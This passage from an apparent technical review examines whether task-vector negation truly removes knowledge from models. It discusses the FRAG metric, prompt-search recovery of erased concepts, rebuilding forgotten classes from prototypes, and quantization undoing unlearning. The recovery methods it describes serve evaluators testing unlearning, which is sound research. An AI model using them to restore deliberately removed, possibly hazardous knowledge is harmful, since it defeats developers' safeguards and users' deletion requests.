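Chen and colleagues found that the distance the weights moved was, on its own, a poor guide to how well unlearning worked. On the 1-billion-weight Llama, another pruning method moved the weights slightly further than FRP did (120.6 versus 111.5), but after relearning, extraction strength averaged 0.203 with that method and 0.085 with FRP. Adding random noise can also move the weights a long way while ruining everything the model does.

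They propose a different measure, called the forget-retain alignment gap or FRAG. For each weight w, they estimate its importance to the two sets from x_f and x_r, the typical sizes of the input that the weight receives on forget and retain text:

forget importance = |w| · x_f / x_r

retain importance = |w| · x_r / x_f

FRAG compares these two lists with the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights. It is the cosine similarity of the squared changes to the forget importances, minus their cosine similarity to the retain importances. A high value means the edit is concentrated on weights that matter mainly for the forget set.

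During training, the gradient for a weight is proportional to that weight's input. If the input is zero on all retain text, fine-tuning on the retain set cannot change the weight and so cannot reverse an edit to it. This protection weakens when the relearning data includes part of the forget set, because the input is then no longer zero.

Across 30 models without severe damage, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of recovery, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the FRP models, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. FRAG mainly separates pruning from methods that change nearly every weight a little, and it ranks those methods against each other much less precisely.

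For plain negation, the formula has two consequences that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. First, changing λ multiplies every squared change by the same number and does not change the cosines, so FRAG predicts no benefit from a larger λ. Second, FRAG gives the same score whether the vector is subtracted or added, even though a model with the vector added performs better on the forget set than before, so FRAG cannot replace a relearning test.

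### A recovery test on negated models

The most direct evidence about recovery after negation comes from models that generate images from written prompts. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue that many methods for erasing a concept teach the model to avoid it only when the prompt contains its name or something similar. After one such method had removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, a computer search still found prompt embeddings that produced the style. These embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and some of those found were far from the embedding of Van Gogh's name.

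To compare such a method with negation, Pham and colleagues trained a small model to draw handwritten digits from a prompt made of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 in two ways:

- **Fine-tuning on the prompt:** they trained the model to draw one of the other nine digits when it received the prompt for 0.
- **Negation:** they trained a copy to draw zeros without using the prompt at all, then subtracted the resulting change in the weights from the original model.

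The prompt was only eight numbers long, so they could search the possible prompts systematically. They let each number take L evenly spaced values, which gives L⁸ possible prompts, or 6,561 for L = 3 and 390,625 for L = 5. A separate classifier checked whether each model had drawn a zero, and they recorded the prompt that worked best at each value of L.

The fine-tuned model still drew zeros with high probability for some prompts. The negated model was less likely to draw one than either the fine-tuned or the original model, even with the most successful prompt at each level of detail. A plausible reason is that the copy learned to draw zeros whatever the prompt, so subtracting its task vector mostly affects the ability to draw a zero, rather than the link between particular prompts and zeros.

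This supports the idea that negation can do more than block certain requests. But the search changed only the inputs, not the weights, so it did not test removal. A few steps of fine-tuning might have restored the zeros. Pham and colleagues compared the negated model with the original and fine-tuned models, but not with a model trained only on the other nine digits. They also say that provably perfect erasure is beyond the scope of their work.

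An optimised input, like a task vector, can itself carry information about what it recovers. Pham and colleagues suspect that for some models a long enough prompt could produce almost anything, so they ask how much detail a prompt needs before it succeeds. A prompt of eight numbers, each with five possible values, carries about 19 bits, far too little to describe a particular picture. A long embedding with many decimal places could carry much more, so recovering a concept with one is weaker evidence that the model still has that concept.

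In full-sized image generators, negation can also damage the rest of the model, especially when the engineer doesn't know what coefficient to use. A coefficient that works for the concept's name may be too small for other prompts. Pham and colleagues use a procedure called Diverse Inversion to find many embeddings that differ from one another and from the concept's name but all make the original model produce the concept. They then choose the coefficient by testing the edited model against all of them. This is still plain negation, but they also modify the method by using the embeddings to select a subset of the weights to edit.

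### How far the other findings apply to negation

Pham and colleagues' experiment does not show what relearning would do to a negated language model. The evidence on gradient ascent, NPO and RMU is relevant, but applying it to negation is an inference.

Negation is most closely related to gradient ascent. If an engineer takes one step of ordinary gradient descent on the forget set, starting from the original model, and subtracts the change with λ = 1, the result is exactly one step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the two methods diverge, because gradient ascent recalculates its direction as the model gets worse, while negation reverses a path along which the model was improving. For small edits they should remain similar, and similar edits should be about equally easy to reverse. Plain negation also changes nearly every weight, as do the methods whose forgotten material was recovered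 most in Chen and colleagues' tests.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses task vectors to compare the directions in which NPO unlearning on WMDP and later fine-tuning moved a model. The fine-tuning moved the model back against the unlearning direction, which the paper gives as the reason NPO's effect was so easy to undo. Negation moves a model in exactly the opposite direction to training on the forget set, so relearning on similar text would probably begin by moving it almost straight back. But a retrained model would also move in roughly that direction while learning the same text, so direction alone cannot distinguish suppression from removal.

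Relearning results for gradient ascent and NPO may not extend to negation, mainly because negation has a different target. Gradient ascent and NPO train the model to give poor answers, which it can do without losing what it knows. The forget-only edit subtracts an estimate of what the forget set contributed to the weights. If the estimate is accurate, much less may remain for relearning to recover.

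The linear example with questions A and B makes this more exact. Suppose the retain data has no overlap with either question. A forget-only vector then records both correct scores, 3 and 5, and subtracting it with λ = 1 lowers both to 0. Relearning A brings B to 2.4, exactly as in the retrained model, so the held-out fact has gone. Other coefficients leave some of it behind:

| Coefficient | Score on B after relearning A, if the correct score is 5 | If the correct score is 9 |
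|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| λ = 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| λ = 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

In this example, subtracting half the vector leaves a result that still depends on the correct score, so half of the information remains. Subtracting one and a half times the vector reverses that dependence. An evaluator could still work out the missing answer from this model, even though it appears to have forgotten more thoroughly.

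The right coefficient would be much harder to find in a real network. The original model may have learned some facts better than others, and the fine-tuned copy may have learned them in different proportions, so no single λ would cancel all of them. The reinforced-model edit should do worse, because its vector consists mostly of what the original model had not yet learned. Subtracting it could make the model appear to have forgotten more while leaving well-learned facts in place. Halving the coefficient on TOFU gave much better forget quality on the largest forget set, but the linear example suggests it could also leave more for relearning to recover.

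TOFU would be convenient for checking these predictions. After removing questions whose answers overlap, an evaluator could fine-tune each model on half of the questions about each author and test it on the rest. Comparing the forget-only and reinforced-model edits, at several coefficients, with the retrained model would measure how much knowledge remains after negation.

### Rebuilding a forgotten image class

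Fine-tuning is not always the best way to recover forgotten knowledge. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found that brief fine-tuning on a few examples did little to restore a forgotten class in an image classifier. It had some success with only one unlearning method, where it also damaged the rest of the model. Their own test restored the class by changing only the final layer.

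Evaluators run a few pictures from the forgotten class through the unlearned classifier and average their features. They replace the final-layer weights for that class with this average, called a prototype, or blend the two to protect accuracy on other classes. The classifier then gives the forgotten label to new pictures whose features resemble the prototype. Ha and colleagues report that this easily restored the classes after various unlearning methods, sometimes with a single picture, and they kept the loss of accuracy on the retained classes to at most 1%. It worked because pictures from the forgotten class still formed a cluster in the classifier's feature space.

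Their examples concern other methods, but negation could leave similar clusters. In *Unmerge*, plain negation did not reliably bring the features closer to the retrained model's. Using a prototype would directly test whether someone could still identify the forgotten classes.

Comparison with the retrained model is essential here too. Researchers originally developed prototypes so that a classifier could recognise new classes from a handful of examples. A network trained on dogs and horses may group pictures of cats together even if it has never trained on one. If a prototype works equally well in the retrained model, the cluster is not evidence that the deleted pictures left a trace. For a deletion request, the only relevant measure is how much better the prototype works in the unlearned model than in the retrained one. Ha and colleagues note that retraining has limits as a standard when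 the goal is to erase a whole concept, and for that goal a cluster may be a problem whatever its origin.

### Recovery by compression

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory and run it faster. Quantization can undo unlearning without any further training. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1 and unlearning lowered one from 0.412 to 0.402, both values round to 0.4 and the edit disappears. An equally small edit survives if it crosses a rounding boundary. For example, lowering a weight from 0.452 to 0.442 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.4.

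Recovery by rounding is cleaner evidence of suppression than recovery by relearning, because rounding adds no information about the forget set. If a model answers forgotten questions correctly again after rounding, and does so more often than the retrained model, the unlearned weights must have contained the answers. But failure to recover the answers by rounding does not show that they are gone, since relearning may still recover them.

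A group led by a different Zhang from the one behind NPO reported this failure in 2025. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, summarise that earlier result and explain it in terms of the rounding step. At 8 bits per weight, unlearned models behaved much as they did at full precision, while at 4 bits they largely went back to their behaviour before unlearning. For a group of weights, the step is

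s = max|W| / 2^(N−1)

where max|W| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign, and N is the number of bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step 16 times as large. Unlearning methods usually train at very low learning rates to protect other knowledge, so their changes to the weights are often smaller than a 4-bit step.

The reinforced-model edit on MUSE shows how quantization could affect negation. At Lee and colleagues' learning rate, no weight could have moved much more than 0.0012 while the copy trained on the news articles. If the largest weight in a group is 0.1, the quantization step is about 0.0008 at 8 bits and 0.0125 at 4 bits. With λ = 1, the largest possible change to a weight would exceed the 8-bit step but be only about a tenth of the 4-bit step. Halving λ would reduce it to about a twentieth of the 4-bit step.

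Rounding does not erase such an edit completely. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of one tenth of a step pushes about one weight in ten over a boundary, and each of those weights moves a full step. The average change stays the same, but it comes from large jumps in a few weights instead of small shifts in all of them. Abitante and colleagues overstate the effect of rounding when they say that the rounded models become the same if most weights keep their rounded values. How much forgetting survives depends on which weights jump, so a developer has to measure it.

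Abitante and colleagues' remedy is to unlearn through LoRA adapters. This lets them use higher learning rates and concentrate the changes, so that more of them are large enough to survive. They merge the adapters into the model before rounding it. They tested Llama-2-7B on MUSE with versions of gradient ascent and NPO, and these are some of their results at 4 bits:

| Method and collection | Measure | Ordinary unlearning | Unlearning with LoRA |
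|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain-set training, books | Utility | 50.17 | 58.10 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training, news | Utility | 40.06 | 44.82 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set predictions held close to the original's, books | Privacy leakage | −25.68 | −5.86 |

The leakage figure is the most relevant to recovery, and with LoRA it came close to the ideal of 0. But the same model also scored near 0 on reproducing passages and answering questions about the novels, well below the retrained model in Lee and colleagues' experiment. LoRA seems to have made the edit more durable, but the edited model still did not match the retrained one.

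Abitante and colleagues did not test negation, but rounding works the same way however the edit is produced. A small coefficient protects the retain set, but the resulting edit is the most likely to disappear in a 4-bit model. Raising the coefficient helps the edit survive rounding but can cause over-unlearning. Negating a merged LoRA adapter may help if its entries are larger, but this is an inference from the results for gradient ascent and NPO.

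Some modified versions of negation may be more vulnerable to this problem. PerTA shrinks the task vector's entries, so more of them may be much smaller than a rounding step. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* treats small changes to the weights as essential for preserving utility. Its method subtracts 0.8 times the task vector and gradually restricts training to 30% of the weights. Concentrating the edit on fewer weights could help the changes survive rounding, but keeping them small would make that less likely. The paper's experiments measure forgetting and utility over a series of deletion requests, but they don't test whether rounding brings back the forgotten knowledge.

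A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model should therefore choose λ by testing the rounded model, since people will use that version. If the full-precision weights are also public, the developer needs to test both versions, because anyone can download the weights and round them.
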